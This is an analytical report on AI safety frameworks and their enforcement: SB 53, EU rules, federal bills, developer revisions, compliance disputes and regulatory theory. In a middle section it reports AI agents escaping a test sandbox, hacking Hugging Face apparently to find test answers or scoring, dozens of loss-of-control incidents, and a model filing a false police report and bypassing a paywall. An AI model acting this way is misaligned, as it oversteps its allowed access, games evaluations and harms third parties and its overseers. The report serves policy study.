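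Companies have good reasons to keep separate documents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, while Anthropic uses the term for much larger threats. But separate documents also let a company keep its most ambitious promises out of the text that a regulator can enforce. Those promises can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

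The legal documents can also be broader than the voluntary ones. The EU code requires developers to cover four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets levels of risk for all four, and the regulator left the company to choose those levels. OpenAI's voluntary framework has no category for manipulation.

### Federal bills and evaluators inside the labs

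Congress is considering three main proposals that would go further, but had passed none of them by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
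| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions |

Under the MONITOR Act, developers would no longer be the only ones deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The SAFE AI Act would let officials see models before release, while a company can still change its plans, much as the Competition and Markets Authority could with Privacy Sandbox. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers have recently released new models far more often than every 18 months.

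OpenAI has begun a voluntary version of resident evaluation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for resolving disputes. This could give the assessors the kind of access that made Microsoft's technical committee useful. But OpenAI can choose to end the pilot, whereas a company could not remove evaluators placed there by law.

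Companies are also trying to shape the legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws and listed steps that Anthropic, which he runs, had already taken towards them. A law based on those steps would require Anthropic to change less than a competitor that had taken none of them, although this does not make the principles wrong.

### Perplexity: firms propose the yardstick

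On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

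Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece, and before each piece it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If the piece that actually comes next had probability pᵢ, then for a passage of N pieces:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 twice and 1/8 twice. The four probabilities multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

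This figure has clear advantages over the frameworks' thresholds. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it without having to judge whether an acceleration is "dramatic", and two people who use the same passage should get the same answer.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks.

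The last objection seems the most damaging. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company whose model had reached the limit could keep adding dangerous skills while the model's perplexity stayed the same. Under the frameworks, companies at least try to measure those skills directly, even if the thresholds are loosely worded.

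Like the charging rule in Google's choice screen auction, the choice of perplexity looks technical, but it would affect which companies reached a limit first and how they could keep improving their models without crossing it. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in the choice, but other researchers can test its objections, so nobody has to take them on trust.

A regulator could remove some of the easier ways to game the measure by choosing the passages itself, keeping them secret and setting a common unit, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. To deal with reinforcement learning, it would also have to test what the models can do.

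## Have AI developers kept to the frameworks they wrote?

AI developers were making safety promises before most of them had a framework. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report the models' abilities and limits. The White House created no way to check whether they kept these promises.

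### How sixteen companies scored on their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

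The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
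| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures in the last row differ only because the study is inconsistent about Palantir. Its text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero on protecting weights, but its table gives Palantir full marks. On either figure, this promise had the least evidence behind it.

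The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got the points for marking such models' output. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%, which is still the best result. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but they have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two tested for every danger on the White House's list.

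A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. We also cannot infer from the scores whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

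A method based on published documents favors companies that publish a lot. But publishing more also gives outsiders more material for finding violations, which may partly explain why OpenAI, the highest scorer, has since faced the most detailed accusations of breaking its own framework.

### How the frameworks changed, and when

A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can revise it rather than break it. The table compares some of the most important revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

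| Revision | Before | After | Timing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests after every three months of further training | Every six months | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security for dangerous models had to stop theft by employees | Employees with access to systems that handle the weights no longer count | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Little public explanation |
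| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Firm promise to delay in only two situations, but regular public risk reports | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | A lone pause would let less careful rivals set the pace |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | One day before o3 and o4-mini | Simpler levels that are easier to apply |
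| OpenAI, April 2025 | Framework covers persuasion | Framework leaves persuasion out | Same | Rules on how people use its products suit this risk better |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | General list of security levels | A recommended level for each threshold, and a plan for deceptive models | One day before an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro | Theft of some models would do more harm than theft of others |
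| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety case before outside release | Also before large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research; manipulation added as a risk | Eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro | Internal use can also be dangerous |

Developers have both tightened and loosened their rules, sometimes in the same document. Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added duties, but in the February 2025 version the company also warned that it might not adopt the measures if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause but promised regular risk reports.

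These companies release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release, which may explain the suspicious timing in several rows. Anthropic's May 2025 revision deserves the most attention because it changed a standard eight days before the company first applied it, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have discovered how vague its wording was only when it had to certify that it had met the standard. Or it may have removed the requirement to stop a determined employee because it could not yet do so. Public information doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, Anthropic could correctly say that it had followed its policy.

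OpenAI's release rule changed less than it appears to in the table. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards and refused to release anything above "medium". Since 2025 it has rated what the model can do and then judged whether the safeguards are good enough. Both versions depend on the company's judgment, but the older one required OpenAI to state a rating for the remaining risk.

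OpenAI also left one change out of its published summary. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the new version no longer required OpenAI to test fine-tuned models (versions given extra training, for instance to bring out a dangerous skill) unless it planned to release the weights. Comparing the two texts is therefore more reliable than relying on the developer's list of changes.

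Anthropic has also admitted breaking its policy. When it published the October 2024 version, it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late, had not been clear about where to record changes to its tests, and might have got slightly better performance from its models with standard techniques. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk to safety. These small failures are among the few that a developer has confirmed.

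### When a framework changed what a developer did

Under the same policy, Anthropic applied the stronger protections for the first time in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the policy's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out. The protections included software that blocks dangerous answers and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which would slow down anyone trying to steal them. The software sometimes blocks legitimate questions from scientists too, and a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to accept that drawback on uncertain evidence.

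OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the company's High level for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and added precautions.

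The clearest delay was to a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, pointing out that nobody could take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's High level. The company released the model on 5 August. Altman did not mention the framework when he announced the delay, so it may not have been the cause, but it set the thresholds that the model had to stay under.

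In the most recent case, OpenAI added safeguards to Astra and released it within days of confirming that the model was rated Critical, the highest rating in the company's framework. The rating subjected the model to stricter conditions but did not prevent its release.

In each of these cases, the framework led the developer to add protections or test more before going ahead with the release. This is what developers promise in the frameworks, and it counts against the view that the frameworks are only publicity. But the companies announced these decisions themselves, and outsiders would seldom hear about a test that a company ran badly or a crossed threshold that it chose to overlook.

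### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over two conditions

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, had been in force for less than six weeks.

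The safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them whenever a model reaches High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers them necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI does not dispute that GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, but argues that the model lacked this autonomy and so did not need the safeguards.

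OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that is skilled at hacking but cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do damage on its own initiative. However, the company also says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its internal safety group. The Midas Project answers that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the second condition exists, whether the safeguards apply depends on long-range autonomy, which only OpenAI assesses and which it admits it cannot measure well.

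OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording is ambiguous, but says it clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either updated the framework before the release or admitted that it had not followed it.

OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because it explained the clause only when its compliance depended on the explanation. If it had amended the framework a month earlier and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows, there would have been little to dispute. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, so it is uncertain whether a developer's own vague drafting would help or hurt it in court.

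The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI laws, but would not say whether it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

A second complaint from the Midas Project, in September 2026, depends less on interpretation. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and published it in May. In it, the company promises to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that there are no tiers in the safety documents for the next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

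Anyone can check the documents and confirm that the tiers are missing. The claim that their absence breaks the law is still only an allegation. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. Instead of the tiers, it had published ratings under its Preparedness Framework, including Astra's.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, which weakens that defence. The ratings under the Preparedness Framework do not substitute for published tiers, because that framework has no category for loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer document. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

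A developer that writes two frameworks has to follow both. The September complaint suggests that OpenAI may have treated its voluntary framework as its real policy and the legally required one as a description of that policy.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of a developer's promises came during research, before any release. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them.

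OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main facts. OpenAI acknowledged in a 26 August report that experimental models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, and had compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. It believed the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them.

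On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed protections that it builds into its public products, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

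Removing the protections is not damning in itself, because the frameworks depend on knowing how well a model can hack, and a developer cannot find that out if the model refuses to try. But without the protections, the test itself is dangerous, and the isolation of the test environment has to prevent the harm they would have prevented. The state's case is strongest on that isolation and the monitoring around it.

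The complaint also claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The paragraph containing this claim does not name a policy. It could refer to the Preparedness Framework or equally to ordinary security rules that OpenAI never published, so it is not a clear allegation, let alone a finding, that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

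### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports from the same filing that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of them.

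That condition may not hold. OpenAI could have told investigators about every escape from a test environment, however brief, and published only the cases that affected someone else. The state says it cannot tell how serious the unpublished cases were because OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

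*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's different account of its conduct. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a process for disclosing further cases. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not explain the difference between 80 and 27.

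OpenAI is right that it is not the only developer with such incidents. Four days before the state sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations brought a case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. But incidents at other developers do not rebut the more specific charge that OpenAI misled people about how well it was controlling its own tests.

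### Why California sued under older laws

The complaint's title page cites a public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets the state use it to allege violations of other statutes. The title page therefore does not by itself rule out an argument based on SB 53.

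One likely reason for the choice is that SB 53 fits the attack badly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

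The older laws also let the state ask for more than SB 53 does, which relies on fines. In this case, Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the practices. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, a typical argument in a nuisance case.

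The Unfair Competition Law allows a fine of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

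A deception claim also requires the state to prove less about the framework itself. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a particular promise, and OpenAI might respond as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. For a deception claim, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public about its test environments with what happened in them, whatever the framework required.

This suggests that SB 53 is better suited to catching companies that fail to publish a document, or contradict one, than companies whose research harms others. That was partly a political choice. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, says the veto was a mistake. SB 1047 would have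 required developers to report any incident in which a model acted without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. It might have covered the attack, though OpenAI could have disputed that the attack demonstrably raised that risk.

SB 53 may still have helped the state indirectly. State investigators asked for information about OpenAI's incidents when the law required the company to have a framework and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the attack in September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

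In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a statute it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

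## What does the earlier record predict for AI safety frameworks?

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and California can penalize the developer for not following it. Governments have regulated mines, medicines, meat and chemical plants in similar ways, and scholars have studied this approach since at least the 1980s. Their research helps explain why some self-designed remedies succeed and others fail.

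### Rules that firms write and governments enforce

Braithwaite (1982) proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that each company write rules suited to its own operations. A regulator would approve the rules or send them back, and breaking an approved rule would be an offence. Braithwaite pointed out that partial versions already existed in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. *Regulatory Theory*, a later collection, credits the article with giving businesses a large role while leaving the state to set norms, monitor and enforce.

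In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to penalties that could close the business. Persuasion works better when the firm knows which penalties come next. Turkey's daily fines, which brought acceptable contracts from Google in about two months, fit this account well.

SB 53 includes only part of this design, because nobody has to approve a framework before it takes effect. The EU's rules come closer, since the Commission can challenge a weak framework directly.

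### When should a regulator ask for a plan?

A regulator that wants cleaner air can require every factory to fit a certain filter, limit how much soot a factory emits, or make each factory study its emissions and write a plan to reduce them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call the third approach by that name and argue that the best of the three depends on whether the regulator can measure results cheaply and whether firms are alike.

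| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and change slowly | Limit the result or require a technology | Require a technology |
| Firms differ or change quickly | Limit the result | Require a plan |

AI safety mostly belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, because nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented, and models change too quickly for a fixed list of safeguards. But the dozen or so AI developers are fairly similar to one another. They build much the same kind of product and worry about much the same dangers, whereas American meat inspectors deal with everything from raw beef to pizza.

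Advance approval is also more affordable when there are so few developers. Coglianese and Lazer explain that checking every plan beforehand costs too much when a regulator oversees thousands of sites. Canada, for instance, approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American regulator, which had less funding, reviewed plans afterwards. A government would need only a small expert staff to review a dozen AI frameworks.

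### Poor plans and safer food

The food rules offer the most useful evidence. In the late 1990s the United States began requiring meat, poultry and seafood plants to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and keep records. Three years after the seafood rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not meet the requirements. In-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000–01 found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42.

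Government inspectors were in those meat plants continuously, so they could see whether workers followed the plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. AI developers would replace their models many times in five years.

Food nevertheless became safer. Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. The government had also set limits for salmonella and tested for it, so the plans were not the only safeguard. No regulator runs an equivalent test on every AI product.

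A Massachusetts law required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of their ideas anyway, presumably because many of the changes saved money. The state credits the law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many other New England states also beat the national average without such a law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these methods can help but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

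Planning works best when the problems a firm finds are cheap to fix. If they are expensive, a duty to fix them can discourage the firm from looking. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a study with a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million and a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The expected result is a loss of $100,000, even before the cost of the study, so the firm would rather not do the study.

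A developer faces the same problem when a test result could require it to delay a model. It could test less thoroughly, or define the threshold so vaguely that no result clearly crosses it. The law therefore needs some check on the tests as well as a duty to act on the results.

### Compliance that is easy to imitate

American courts can cut a convicted company's fine by up to 60% if it had an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that a company can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and that courts struggle to tell whether it works. For example, over 90% of the largest American companies had an ethics code, but many studies found that these codes had no significant effect on employees' conduct. Honest companies also have to buy expensive programmes to protect themselves in court.

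The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a related process in employment law. Employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of compliance. In effect, employers helped define what the law required of them. Krawiec cites lower courts that accepted an anti-harassment policy and a complaint procedure as sufficient in themselves.

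Something similar may be happening with AI. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that those frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. It also reports governance researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that companies have a strong incentive to comply superficially because pausing development is so costly.

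Krawiec does not claim that letting firms take part in regulation always fails, and her evidence concerns ethics codes and diversity training rather than technical safeguards. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a test of its hacking skills, but it is much harder to test whether an ethics code has made employees more honest.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the problem mathematically for an AI supplier and its business customers. Customers demand a minimum of documentation, and the supplier provides only that, because more openness would cost money and make the supplier easier to punish. The supplier's spending on preventing harm then depends on how likely someone is to find evidence against it. Customers who cannot easily switch suppliers have less reason to look for that evidence.

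In their worked example, harm is 60% likely if the supplier does nothing.

| Conditions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0% |

The numbers are invented, and no real audit would reduce the risk to zero, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. Strong audits work even when customers cannot switch suppliers, and incident reports add evidence that the supplier does not control. Liability for the harm itself gives the supplier a reason to prevent it even if nobody can inspect its safeguards.

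### When is an offer worth accepting?

*Optimal Enforcement of Competition Policy* (Gautier and Petit, 2015) examines a regulator that does not know whether a firm has caused major or minor harm. Prosecuting would reveal which, but it costs money and may fail because the law is unclear.

Suppose major harm amounts to 100 and minor harm to 40, and both are equally likely. The regulator wins 90% of its cases and spends 30 on each prosecution. A firm that caused minor harm expects to lose 36 in court (90% of 40), so it will reject any settlement above 36. If the regulator wants to settle every case, it can ask for no more than 36, so a firm that caused major harm also pays only 36.

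The regulator does better if it insists on 90 and prosecutes any firm that refuses. A firm that caused major harm will accept because it expects to lose 90 in court, while a firm that caused minor harm will refuse and go to trial. The table adds up the losses under each policy, counting remaining harm, overly strict or unnecessary remedies, and the expense of prosecution.

| Policy | Regulator wins 90% of cases | Regulator wins 60% of cases |
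|---|---|---|
| Prosecute everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Settle with everyone | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Settle only for strong offers | 24 | Threat not credible |

In the last cell, prosecuting a firm that caused minor harm would cost 30 and recover 24 on average. Firms know the regulator would drop such a case, so none of them would make a strong offer.

The Commission's handling of Samsung and Motorola illustrates the selective policy. It investigated both phone makers over similar uses of patents, but it prosecuted Motorola and settled with Samsung, which ended up with the stricter terms. The Rambus case illustrates the danger of settling when the regulator knows too little. Gautier and Petit note that many of Rambus's royalty rates were already below the cap it offered.

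In the model, the regulator has all the bargaining power, although in practice the firm usually drafts the offer and can start low. Even so, the model clearly implies that California would do better to take an early AI case to judgment than to settle it. Courts have not yet decided what counts as breaking a safety framework, so the law is at its least clear. A ruling would clarify it and also strengthen California's position in later negotiations.

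### How large must a fine be?

Gautier and Petit deliberately leave out deterrence, the effect of a penalty on what firms do in the first place. An example with invented figures shows the main difficulty.

An effective remedy would cost a firm €400 million a year, and a cosmetic one €50 million. A case takes four years. By choosing the cosmetic remedy, the firm saves €350 million a year, or €1,400 million before the regulator reaches a decision. If the firm has a 30% chance of being caught, the expected fine outweighs the saving only when

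0.3 × fine > €1,400 million

The fine must therefore exceed about €4,700 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | Fine needed (€ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 4,700 |
| The chance of being caught rises to 60% | 2,300 |
| The case takes two years | 2,300 |
| The firm also owes €1,300 million in damages if caught | 3,400 |
| The firm earns 10% a year on what it saves | 5,400 |
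| A firm that is not caught keeps the cosmetic remedy for ten years | 9,600 |

Halving the length of a case does as much good as doubling the chance of catching the firm. Both are probably easier than doubling the fine, since the law usually caps fines.

The example leaves out bad publicity, which can cost a firm more than a fine, and the many managers who obey the law without calculating whether it is profitable. A firm may also choose a weak design by honest mistake. On the other hand, a firm that drives its rivals out of business during those four years may keep the benefit long after it changes its conduct. The actual savings in the Apple, Google and Meta cases are unknown, so the example cannot show whether their fines of €200 million to €500 million were too small.

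SB 53's fines can do little to deter violations on their own. If a company has a 30% chance of being caught, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation outweighs a saving of no more than $300,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the law applies most fully, takes in that much in about five hours. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, which at the same odds would outweigh a saving of up to €360 million.

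Fines deter too little when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. A developer whose model contributed to a pandemic, for example, could not pay for the damage. This is a strong reason to check safeguards before release instead of relying on penalties afterwards.

### Where AI frameworks look weaker than earlier remedies

Researchers could measure the effect of a browser choice screen within months. The disasters that AI frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, so a bad framework can look successful for years. If poor safeguards led to a disaster once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 77% chance of going five years without one.

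Rivals that stood to lose business reported that Microsoft had failed to show its browser choice screen. An AI company is also at a disadvantage when a competitor skips an expensive safeguard, but the leading developers' frameworks let it respond by relaxing its own safeguards, which is cheaper than pursuing a long complaint. Campaign groups such as the Midas Project have taken on some of the reporting that rivals might have done, although they mostly have to rely on published documents.

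The developer also runs most of the tests. Google had better data than anyone else about Privacy Sandbox, but other advertising companies could run their own experiments. Few outsiders have access to an unreleased AI model, and fewer can examine it without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited and that no standardised external audits existed.

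Finally, a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Commitments to the Commission bind a firm for years, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to publish and explain its changes. Developers can therefore correct mistakes quickly, which matters in a new field, but they can also withdraw a promise they would otherwise break.

### Where they look stronger

Google gained users when its choice screen failed, but an AI developer gains nothing from an attack that uses its model. Such an attack could ruin the company or harm its employees. Food companies have a similar interest in not poisoning their customers. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that this interest weakens when nobody can trace an illness to a particular factory. It may be just as hard to prove which AI model helped an attacker, particularly if the attacker used several.

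A shared fear of disaster can help an industry regulate itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes American nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. After major accidents damaged every operator's reputation, the companies worked through a common body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has close links to the industry's mutual insurer. But a federal regulator could still revoke a plant's licence, and the threat of stricter regulation helped sustain the system. AI developers have an industry association but no licences for a regulator to revoke, and they compete much harder to be first with a new product.

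Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects certain workers who report serious dangers, a protection the food rules lacked when critics warned that plants could falsify their records. Many AI researchers also care about safety for its own sake. A former OpenAI employee has already spotted a change that the company left out of its summary.

That was possible because the frameworks are public, whereas heavy redaction hid much of what Google's and Facebook's privacy assessors had done. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, or a framework with the report on a new model. But public texts are little help in checking whether a company has kept its promises about security or internal testing, because that evidence stays inside the company.

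These advantages make it easier to catch a developer that contradicts what it has published, but they help much less when the developer's tests are poor or its thresholds are vague.

### Do lessons from other industries carry over?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, defend the comparison with food and chemicals. They argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for uniform design rules or performance tests to cover it. They would instead require developers to plan, test and correct problems continuously, with outsiders able to audit the results. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona at night, and Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing in the dark.

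Much of their argument depends on the variety of AI products, which is less of an obstacle for a law that covers a few large developers and a short list of dangers. They also accept fixed rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to someone who asks how to harm themselves. California or the EU could similarly require certain security measures for the most dangerous models and leave the rest to the developers.

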